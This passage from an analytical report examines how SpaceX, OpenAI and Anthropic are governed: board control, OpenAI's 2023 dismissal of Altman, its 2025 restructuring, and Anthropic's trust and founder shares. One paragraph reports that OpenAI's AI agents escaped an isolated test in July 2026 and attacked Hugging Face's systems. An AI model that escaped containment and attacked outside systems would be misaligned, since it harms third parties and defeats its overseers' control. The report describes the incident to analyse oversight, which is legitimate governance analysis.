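The pension funds could not credibly threaten to stay away, because much of their money follows market indexes. Levine and colleagues acknowledged that they would end up holding SpaceX if the main indexes admitted it. An index provider could refuse to admit it. S&P Dow Jones Indices barred new companies with several share classes from the S&P 500 in 2017, but dropped the ban in 2023. Such a ban reduces demand for a company's shares, which gives its founder a reason to accept equal votes. But the ban is hard to sustain because it also leaves index investors without a stake in some of the most valuable companies.

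In October 2026, SpaceX's board formed a special committee to consider a merger with Tesla, after Musk called the idea a good one. Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reports that Tesla formed its own committee to explore a deeper relationship with SpaceX. Tesla's other shareholders have enough votes to block a merger, but SpaceX's other shareholders could block one only if Musk agreed to give them the separate vote that the pension officials requested.

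### Would a seven-year sunset work?

The Council of Institutional Investors wants the exchanges to make new dual-class companies give all shares equal votes within seven years of listing, unless each class of shareholders votes to extend the dual-class structure, so a founder could not extend it alone. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) similarly proposed that only shareholders unconnected to the controller could approve an extension.

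Some evidence supports the timing. Cremers and his co-authors found that dual-class companies were worth more than similar companies for about six years, and less from the seventh. But that is an average, and a fixed date would also remove protection from founders who were still doing well. R Street Institute's *Time-Based Sunsets and the Problem of Early Unifications of Dual-Class-Share Structures* opposes a compulsory sunset as harmful to important companies and their shareholders, and would let founders and investors decide.

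A sunset's effect depends on the founder's economic stake. If Meta switched to equal votes, Zuckerberg's share of the votes would drop from 60.8 to about 13.5 percent, and other shareholders could replace the board. Levine and colleagues put Musk's economic stake in SpaceX at about 42 percent, based on press reports. With equal votes and 80 percent turnout, he would still have more than half of the votes cast. SpaceX would also have to end the Class B holders' right to elect 51 percent of the directors and their veto over Musk's removal. Merging the two classes would do that, but reducing the votes per share might not.

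The exchanges could impose a sunset rule, but they have reasons not to. They compete for listings, and a founder who dislikes one exchange's rules can go to another. Their strongest penalty, delisting, also hurts outside shareholders by making their shares harder to sell.

### Limits in other countries

Competition has shaped the rules abroad too. Lin (2017) records that Singapore's exchange agreed to admit dual-class companies to stay competitive. Hong Kong's exchange followed in 2018 with rules that limited the stronger shares to ten votes each and reserved at least 10 percent of the votes for other shareholders. The extra votes ended if their holder died, left the board or transferred the shares.

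These caps would have made little difference to the founders discussed here, because Meta's and SpaceX's supervoting shares carry ten votes each, and even at SpaceX the other shareholders have more than 10 percent of the votes. Another of the 2018 rules matters more for the board. It gave every share one vote when shareholders appointed or removed an independent director, and independent directors had to make up at least a third of the board. Under such a rule, Zuckerberg would have only about 13.5 percent of the votes on those seats. He could still choose the other two-thirds of the board, so the independent directors could question him but could not dismiss him.

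Canada requires dual-class companies to have a "coattail" provision, which lets holders of shares with weaker voting rights join a takeover on the same terms as the controller. The provision gets them a fair price when control changes hands but gives them no say over when that happens. Yvan Allaire urged the United States to adopt it in a 2019 article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

### People who own no shares

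All these checks belong to shareholders. Someone who is harmed by a company's product but owns no shares in the company cannot bring a derivative suit or vote on extending a sunset clause. They may be able to sue for the injury, and a government may act, as the states did against Meta over child safety. Those cases can force a company to pay or change a product, but they do not normally give anyone else the power to choose its directors.

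Most of the checks also come late. A court can sometimes block a deal before it closes, and a separate shareholder vote happens beforehand, but both apply only when there is a deal. If SpaceX released a dangerous AI model and Musk gained nothing from it that other shareholders did not, there would be no conflict of interest to review. Shareholders could allege that the directors had failed to supervise the company, but generally only after it had suffered a loss. The pension officials' six requests would not have changed this much, since none gave anyone but shareholders a say in choosing SpaceX's board.

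## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive?

SpaceX's public investors have no say over who sits on its board. OpenAI's investors had none in November 2023 either, but there the power belonged to the directors of a nonprofit, which controlled the company that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder, had no direct equity and no shareholder votes to protect him. The directors dismissed him on Friday, November 17. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and most of them lost their seats.

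### A board of six

The nonprofit had no shareholders, so its directors chose new directors themselves. They could also remove one another, which the directors of an ordinary Delaware company cannot do. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left by July and the rest could not agree on replacements. The remaining six were Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; and three outsiders. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

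In October 2023, Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with the caution of its rival Anthropic. Altman told her that the paper had harmed the company, and then talked to other directors about removing her. According to press reports, some directors compared what he had told them and concluded that he had misrepresented their views to each other, for instance by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner to go. A person familiar with Altman's view told The New Yorker that he had been clumsy but had not tried to manipulate the board. In March 2024, Altman said he should have handled the disagreement with "more grace and care".

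Toner's seat mattered because the board had only six members and dismissing Altman took four votes. Altman and Brockman had two of the six votes, so the other four directors all had to agree. If a supporter of Altman had replaced Toner, the board would have split three to three and Altman would have stayed.

In October 2025, Sutskever gave sworn evidence for a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Most of the supporting screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He did not show Altman the memo because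 he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

### Five days in November

The four directors dismissed Altman by video call and removed Brockman from the board. The main reason they gave publicly was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power but had no seat on the board, learned of the decision minutes before the announcement. Brockman resigned from the company that evening.

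The directors had made Murati interim chief executive, but she soon joined the executives trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Bloomberg reported that Shear was prepared to leave unless the board could document its reasons for dismissing Altman. Sutskever testified that the directors also discussed a merger that weekend under which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but the two companies did not merge.

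Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group, and offered jobs to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to join them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). In a letter, they told the directors to resign and bring back Altman and Brockman. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

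Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of their stakes in OpenAI that valued the company at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the purchase in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned. Many employees would have signed the letter anyway, out of loyalty to Altman and anger at an unexplained decision, so it is impossible to tell from the letter how much the money mattered.

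### Who left the board and who joined

| Director in November 2023 | Part in the dismissal | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Dismissed | Returned as chief executive that month and as a director in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | Removed from the board | Returned as president, but not as a director |
| Ilya Sutskever | Voted for it | Lost his seat; left OpenAI in May 2024 |
| Helen Toner | Voted for it | Left the board |
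| Tasha McCauley | Voted for it | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Voted for it | Stayed |

The outgoing directors negotiated the new board with Altman's side. They secured an outside investigation and kept Altman and Brockman off the board at first. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a director. The employees' letter had named Taylor as someone they would accept.

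In March 2024, the board added three more outsiders, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had resigned as Facebook's lead independent director in 2019, and gave Altman his seat back. Gioino writes that Altman selected the current board, a view she draws from an interview with the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried. Her claim goes further than the public record. Altman strongly influenced the settlement, but so did the directors who had just dismissed him, and one of them is still on the board.

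### The review and the sworn evidence

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board, interviewing dozens of people and reading more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the previous directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products, the pace of development or its finances. It also found that they had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct had not required it. According to the summary, they acted quickly, without a full inquiry, and did not warn important partners or give Altman a chance to respond. They had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

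The summary is useful but hard to check, because OpenAI has not released the full report or the evidence behind it. The new board commissioned the review after Altman had returned.

At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, former directors testified that Altman had misled them, Gioino reports. Toner had already said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. OpenAI has said he had no personal financial interest in the fund. The jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026, but his case concerned OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled the board or whether it was right to dismiss him.

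People still disagree about how far safety motivated the directors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, write that the directors apparently acted at least partly because they believed OpenAI's safety mission required it, which seems to contradict WilmerHale. But the two accounts may differ less than this suggests, because part-time directors depend on the chief executive to tell them whether safety procedures are working. If they stop trusting him, they lose their main way of supervising safety, even if no particular product worries them.

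### Poor preparation or an unusable power?

One explanation for the board's defeat is that it handled the dismissal badly. It had no successor whom the staff would accept, and its interim chief executive wanted Altman back. It did not give Microsoft time to prepare or show employees evidence for its decision. Sutskever, who had wanted the dismissal, testified that the process was rushed and that the directors were inexperienced. Even Shear, whom the directors had chosen, wanted better reasons for the dismissal than they had given him.

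The directors had some excuse for the secrecy. They expected Altman to mobilise his supporters as soon as he heard of the plan, and events after the announcement suggest that they were right about how many he had. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 book about Altman, they also withheld examples because these would have exposed Murati as a source. But a board that cannot reveal its evidence can commission an investigation before a dismissal, or suspend the chief executive during one. WilmerHale's review took about three months, and secrecy would have been hard to keep for that long, but an investigator's report would have given the board something to show employees when it announced the dismissal.

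The other explanation is that no amount of preparation would have worked. OpenAI depended on scarce researchers, and Microsoft was offering to hire them together, under the same leader and with the same supplier of computing power. Each signature on the threat to resign also made it safer for the next person to sign. One employee who resigns in protest gives up a good job, but 700 who leave together for a new employer keep most of what they value. A detailed account of Altman's conduct would not have removed Microsoft's offer or revived the share sale.

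Poor preparation probably explains why the board lost so completely. With a credible successor and a written case for dismissing Altman, it might have kept enough researchers for OpenAI to survive without him. It would still have needed Microsoft to stay neutral, and Microsoft had good commercial reasons to keep the team together, at OpenAI or elsewhere. The board could use its legal power only if employees and Microsoft, as a supplier, tolerated the result, much as investors could remove the founders of Uber and WeWork only once those founders needed something from them.

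Much of the evidence that the directors withheld is now public, and Altman is still chief executive, though he now answers to a different board. A Wall Street Journal investigation that Mint republished in April 2026 found that OpenAI's largest investors supported him, although some shareholders had privately suggested Taylor as a successor. Fried and Reiter conclude that the dismissal backfired by the directors' own standards, because many of the most safety-minded researchers later left as well.

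### The structure since October 2025

The dismissal started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but changed the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and that OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity. People who own no shares therefore have a legal representative at OpenAI, which they lack at Meta or SpaceX.

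On October 28, 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. At that point the Foundation held 26 percent of the company, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, that lets it appoint all of the company's directors and replace them at any time, so its control does not depend on its 26 percent stake.

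The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract with OpenAI, gives the Foundation "sole" power to appoint directors but does not describe its power to remove them as sole. Shareholders might therefore also be able to remove directors, though this would be of limited use because the Foundation would choose the replacements.

The Foundation keeps these rights as long as it holds the Class N stock, and its board decides whether to give the stock up. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to a charter amendment that would end its sole right to appoint directors. The notice gives the state time to object or go to court, but the state has no explicit veto under the contract.

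The company's charter must also require its directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide matters of safety and security. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to balance the two.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Both attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers.

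Altman sits on the boards of both the company and the Foundation. Under ordinary majority rules, five of the company's nine directors could dismiss him as chief executive. The Foundation could also remove him by replacing the company's board, which would take six of the Foundation board's 11 votes. Only two of the Foundation's directors, Kolter and Christiano, are not on the company's board, so at least four of the six votes would have to come from people who sit on both. The Foundation is therefore unlikely to overrule the company's board unless that board is already divided.

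OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance and keeps its mission and commercial success together. A shared board also has better information about the business than a separate one. But a director who has approved a product for commercial reasons in one role will find it awkward to reject it in the other. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), thinks the settlement was stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but says of directors on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

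Both states required that within a year a second director, besides Kolter, serve only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026, the Foundation instead added two people to both boards: David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, saw the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing, possibly in 2027. Both banks are OpenAI customers, according to the *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring.

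The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. This plainly satisfied Delaware, which had asked for a total of two directors who serve only the Foundation. California's contract calls for "at least one current" director to serve only the Foundation. A strict reading could limit this to someone who was already a director in October 2025 and would have had to leave the company's board. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics of the company, accepts that the appointment met the requirement, though it calls this the bare minimum.

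Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and advises a US government centre that tests AI models, where he will stay out of matters involving OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Whatever influence Altman had over the appointment, the board chose someone who did not think the company was already safe enough.

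### Who decides whether to release a model

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates then makes the first decision on whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision by requiring safeguards or halting a release, even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. California also required the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract or explained which actions it covers. The committee might have to approve every important release in advance, or it might only be able to step in when it objects. In the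 second case, the committee would depend much more on what the company chose to tell it.

Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its questions before a final review had delayed others. He reported no resistance from the company. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows which models were involved or why. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told reporters in 2025 that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The two requested delays are some evidence against that, though delaying a product hurts the business much less than cancelling it.

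The committee's members all have other jobs, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it has its own staff. OpenAI had named four members by October 2025, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). If all four remain, Christiano is the fifth, and he and Kolter need only one other vote for a majority. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which the nonprofit was never meant to do, but he did not mention its duty to supervise the company.

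The power to halt a release also does not prevent models from causing harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The committee's approval right may have covered such tests, since they concern security. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation.

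California sued the Foundation and the company over the attack on November 16, 2026. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of ignoring warnings and misleading the public about its safety practices. The state is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. An OpenAI spokesman told reporters that the suit singles the company out for a problem found at every major AI laboratory (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The suit relies on consumer protection and public nuisance law, and none of the reported remedies would change who appoints OpenAI's directors.

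### Who can replace the Foundation's directors

The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter call such a board self-perpetuating and point out that OpenAI's investors have no power to remove its members. Microsoft could not replace any of the Foundation's directors, although it held a slightly larger stake than the Foundation when the restructuring closed. The attorneys general can sue if directors breach their duties or break the 2025 agreements, but they do not appoint directors.

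A self-perpetuating board protects its directors from investors, who might prefer more profit and less caution, but not from one another. In 2023, four directors removed two colleagues, and a few weeks earlier Altman had been trying to have Toner removed. A chief executive who sits on such a board helps choose the people who supervise him, unless the board keeps him out of those decisions. Nine of the 11 current directors joined after Altman's return, which gives a co-option score of 0.82. As with other founders, the score does not show who picked the directors, and it counts Kolter and Christiano as co-opted like the other seven.

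If OpenAI listed on the stock market, holders of the Class N stock would still control the appointment of directors, so public shareholders would not automatically get a vote. A listing could bring new pressure to change this arrangement. Fried told Gioino that if the structure lowered OpenAI's valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

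### Altman's outside investments

Some of the directors who dismissed Altman had worried that they knew too little about his personal investments to judge the deals he pursued for OpenAI. He has owned stakes in hundreds of startups, some of which do business with the company. After he returned, the new board said it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an audit committee to review conflicts, but it never published the details.

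Altman's conflicts of interest are unusually sharp because he has no direct equity in OpenAI. Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument about controllers with small stakes implies that he could gain financially from a deal that enriched one of his other companies, however much OpenAI overpaid. Their argument leaves out any non-financial reasons he may have to care a great deal about OpenAI.

Altman is one of the largest investors in Helion, a nuclear fusion company, and put in $375 million in 2021. When Helion began to run short of cash, he proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in it at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times Helion's value in January 2025. OpenAI employees who considered the request doubted that the technology would work. OpenAI refused to invest, which suggests that someone there could say no to him.

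OpenAI nevertheless agreed to a deal giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion then cited the contract to potential investors. Altman had recused himself from OpenAI's decisions about Helion, but he had already proposed the investment, and everyone involved knew he would benefit. He had also asked SoftBank to invest in Helion while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. He left Helion's board in March 2026.

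*OpenAI Report Card* puts Altman's personal stakes in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI at more than $2 billion, citing evidence from the Musk trial. It also describes a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the agreement with California. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held Cerebras shares. D'Angelo's stake is particularly awkward because he is one of the outside directors who should be checking Altman's conflicts. Taylor also has a potential conflict because he runs the software company Sierra, an OpenAI partner.

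In May 2026, the campaign group EyesOnOpenAI told California's attorney general that the Cerebras holdings were evidence of self-dealing and that OpenAI should have followed the state's approval procedure for such transactions (ArcaMax). That procedure may not apply, because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. A shared investment does not prove that OpenAI paid too much, and OpenAI needs so many chips and so much electricity that it would probably have dealt with some of these suppliers anyway.

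California's contract with OpenAI requires the company to have a conflict-of-interest policy and an audit committee made up only of independent directors. The board decides which directors count as independent. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain could find no public confirmation of who sat on the committee, or that it existed in the required form. A House committee opened an investigation into Altman's dealings in May 2026, and ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine them before OpenAI goes public.

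## Who chooses and removes the directors of Anthropic?

Two groups choose the directors of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A trust with no financial stake in the company elects and removes four of the seven directors. The company's seven co-founders hold enough votes to decide the other three. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is one of the co-founders, but he cannot direct either group alone.

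This arrangement took its present form shortly before Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Papers and articles from before October 2026 describe different terms, so some of their conclusions no longer hold.

### Two shares that decide the board

Anthropic has five classes of shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Two of the classes consist of a single share each.

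| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the other three directors | No |
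| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on a few special matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust dates from 2023. Its designers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that the Class T stock would let the trustees elect a growing number of directors. At first they chose one of five. Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust, notes that Anthropic announced on April 14, 2026, that Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, had joined the board, giving trust-appointed directors a majority.

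The founders' share is much newer. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and finds no such share in the first. The company asked its shareholders to approve the share in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

The Class F share does not carry a fixed number of votes. If the Class A shares have N votes between them, the founders' share has F votes, where

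F / (F + N) = 0.501, so F = (0.501 / 0.499) × N ≈ 1.004N.

One share therefore narrowly outvotes all the Class A shares together, however many the company issues. At Meta, by contrast, Zuckerberg would lose his majority if he sold enough stock. Anthropic's founders together hold roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their holding. Fulfilling those pledges would leave them with about 2 percent of the company and the same 50.1 percent of the vote. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away as much as 98 percent of their holding and keep a say over the one share.

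The founders can also vote their own Class A shares as they like. These give each of them another 1.6 percent of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Shares of founders and insiders before and after the offering*. If all seven agree, they have about 61 percent of the vote.

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can direct the Class F share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Some decisions require more than a majority, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. If the founders cannot reach a majority, Founder LLC generally splits its votes in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders. Benjamin Mann, often called an eighth co-founder, is not a member.

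The Straits Times reported in September that the founders' three seats would go to Amodei, his sister Daniela, and a third person the company had not yet named. Daniela is Anthropic's president and chairs the board.

### When the shares lapse

Neither share has an end date. The founders' share starts to lapse if fewer than three eligible founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, and Anthropic takes it back without payment after another 450 days. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the founders' rights. The Straits Times reports that founders' successors count towards the three, which could postpone the lapse for a long time.

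Once the Class F share is gone, the Class A shareholders elect the three directors and decide general matters, while the trust keeps its four seats. The board also becomes staggered, as a Reuters report on KSL explains. This could weaken the trust just as it becomes the most powerful voter, because it could then remove its own directors only for cause unless the charter provided otherwise.

The Class T share could also cease to exist before the founders' share does. The prospectus allows for this to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", though directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose. If the founders' share still existed, its 50.1 percent would presumably decide all seven seats.

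### Can shareholders still overrule the trust?

The power to overrule the trust survived the listing, but it seems to have passed from investors to insiders.

Under the older terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could change or end the trust without the trustees' consent. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts the threshold for one of two routes at 75 percent of the voting power until November 2024. From then on, it puts the general threshold at 85 percent and applies the 75 percent figure to the founders' voting shares. These numbers come from a machine-written summary, so they are less reliable than the existence of the override. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust, and that Fried and Reiter saw this as the key difference from OpenAI.

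That description is now out of date. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October prospectus, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees vote through their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Outside investors cannot overrule the trust on their own. Lichtenberg quotes the prospectus's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes, and Amazon and Google hold Class N shares without general voting rights. Stokel-Walker likewise found that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties.

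Coverage of the listing has focused on the 50.1 percent figure, with little on how large a vote an override needs. If a simple majority of each group is enough, four founders and half of the employees' votes could undo the trust. An 85 percent threshold would protect the trustees much better in normal times, but it might not in a crisis. Within days of Altman's firing, nearly all of OpenAI's employees had signed the letter demanding his return.

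The change prevents investors who want more profit from abolishing the trust by themselves, but it creates a new danger by giving that power to Amodei's co-founders and staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, its employees could only threaten to leave, but in the same situation Anthropic's employees could also vote. This power should end when the founders' share lapses, because the employees' Class E shares expire with it.

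### How the board could dismiss Amodei

The trust can replace most of the board, and the board can dismiss Amodei. The trust cannot dismiss him itself, as an Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* interprets the prospectus the same way. The votes in this table assume that directors and trustees both decide by simple majority.

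| Step | Votes needed | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees learn of a problem | None | What the company must tell them, and when |
| The board votes on dismissing Amodei | Four of seven directors | Whether the bylaws require more |
| If the vote fails, the trust replaces directors who opposed it | Three of the four current trustees | The trustees' own voting rule, and whether they must give notice |
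| The new board votes | Four of seven directors | Whether the new directors agree with the trustees |
| The founders and employees try to overrule the trust | Unknown | The threshold, and how fast they could act |

If the three directors whom the founders elect all supported Amodei, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote to remove him. If one of them dissented, he would stay, at least until the trust replaced that person. One of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the others, according to thezvi, and if anyone else has a say in filling it, the trust could fall one vote short.

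New directors, too, would have to use their own judgement, and because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they would have to consider more than its mission. The trustees could choose people who already shared their doubts about Amodei, but could not order them to dismiss him.

The founders could not reverse a dismissal by replacing the three directors they elect, because the trust's four directors would remain. But Amodei might well stay on the board, because the founders could keep electing him. He might also keep his vote in Founder LLC. The Straits Times reports that a founder can lose that vote by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". Dismissal for poor judgement might not count as cause.

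In Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, recalls investors and clients asking in November 2023 whether Anthropic's board could dismiss its chief executive, as OpenAI's had. He told them it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that it could. Israel's answer was more defensible then than it would be now, because the trust chose only one director in five at the time.

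Anthropic's structure avoids one of OpenAI's weaknesses. Before the board dismissed him, Altman was talking to other directors about removing Helen Toner, whose vote turned out to be decisive. Amodei could not remove a trust-elected director by persuading other directors, because only the trustees can remove one without cause.

### How independent are the trustees?

The founders helped select the first trustees. Anthropic said in 2023 that its board had chosen them after a long search, and that they would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. If those rules still apply, the founders have no direct vote on new trustees, but the succession began with a group they approved. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called choosing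 five people for such a job "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

Only one of the first five trustees, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains, so the founders' early influence has probably faded somewhat. Shah chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation. The other trustees in October 2026 were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* still listed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a trustee in the summer.

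None of the four became known through work in AI safety. Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the original trustees, and thezvi thinks the trust now looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. People with experience of large institutions may be well suited to choosing directors, but they would find it harder to tell whether a chief executive was playing down a technical danger and would rely more on what the company or outside experts told them.

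Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, meaning they don't profit when its shares rise. This is stricter than the exchanges' independence tests, which allow a director to own a large stake. The condition still allows a fee, and a generous one could make a trustee reluctant to lose the position. Reports on the prospectus don't specify how much Anthropic pays the trustees, whether they can remove a colleague before a term ends, or what information they can demand. Their access to information matters most, because trustees who hear about the company mainly from its managers have little reason to replace a director.

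The directors the trustees choose can own shares. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder who left Facebook's board in 2019, is Anthropic's lead independent director. A charitable fund he established has expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of Anthropic's stock. He would not profit personally from the fund's gains, but he would have a reason to care about the share price.

### The president's seat on the nominating committee

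Anthropic's audit and pay committees consist entirely of independent directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Who owns the company and who really calls the shots?*. Its nominating committee includes Daniela Amodei, who is not independent. Nasdaq would normally forbid this, but Anthropic qualifies for an exemption as a controlled company. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* attributes that status to the trust's power to elect most of the board.

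The exemption is hard to defend at Anthropic on the usual ground that the controller would decide the election anyway. Anthropic's controller is the trust, but the exemption gives a committee seat to a manager whom the trust's directors are supposed to supervise and who is also the chief executive's sister.

How much her seat on the committee matters depends on what the committee does. The founders can already decide who fills three of the board seats, so she gains little influence over those. If the committee also finds or screens candidates for the trust's seats, she could influence which people the trustees consider. The trustees could limit that influence by running their own search and treating the committee's suggestions as advice.

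The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Neither works for Amodei. But Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus explicitly requiring that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' replies

According to the prospectus, the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Anthropic says such shareholders might have resisted some of its choices, such as not developing image or video generators so that it can use its computing power for research and safety, and restricting access to Mythos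 Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

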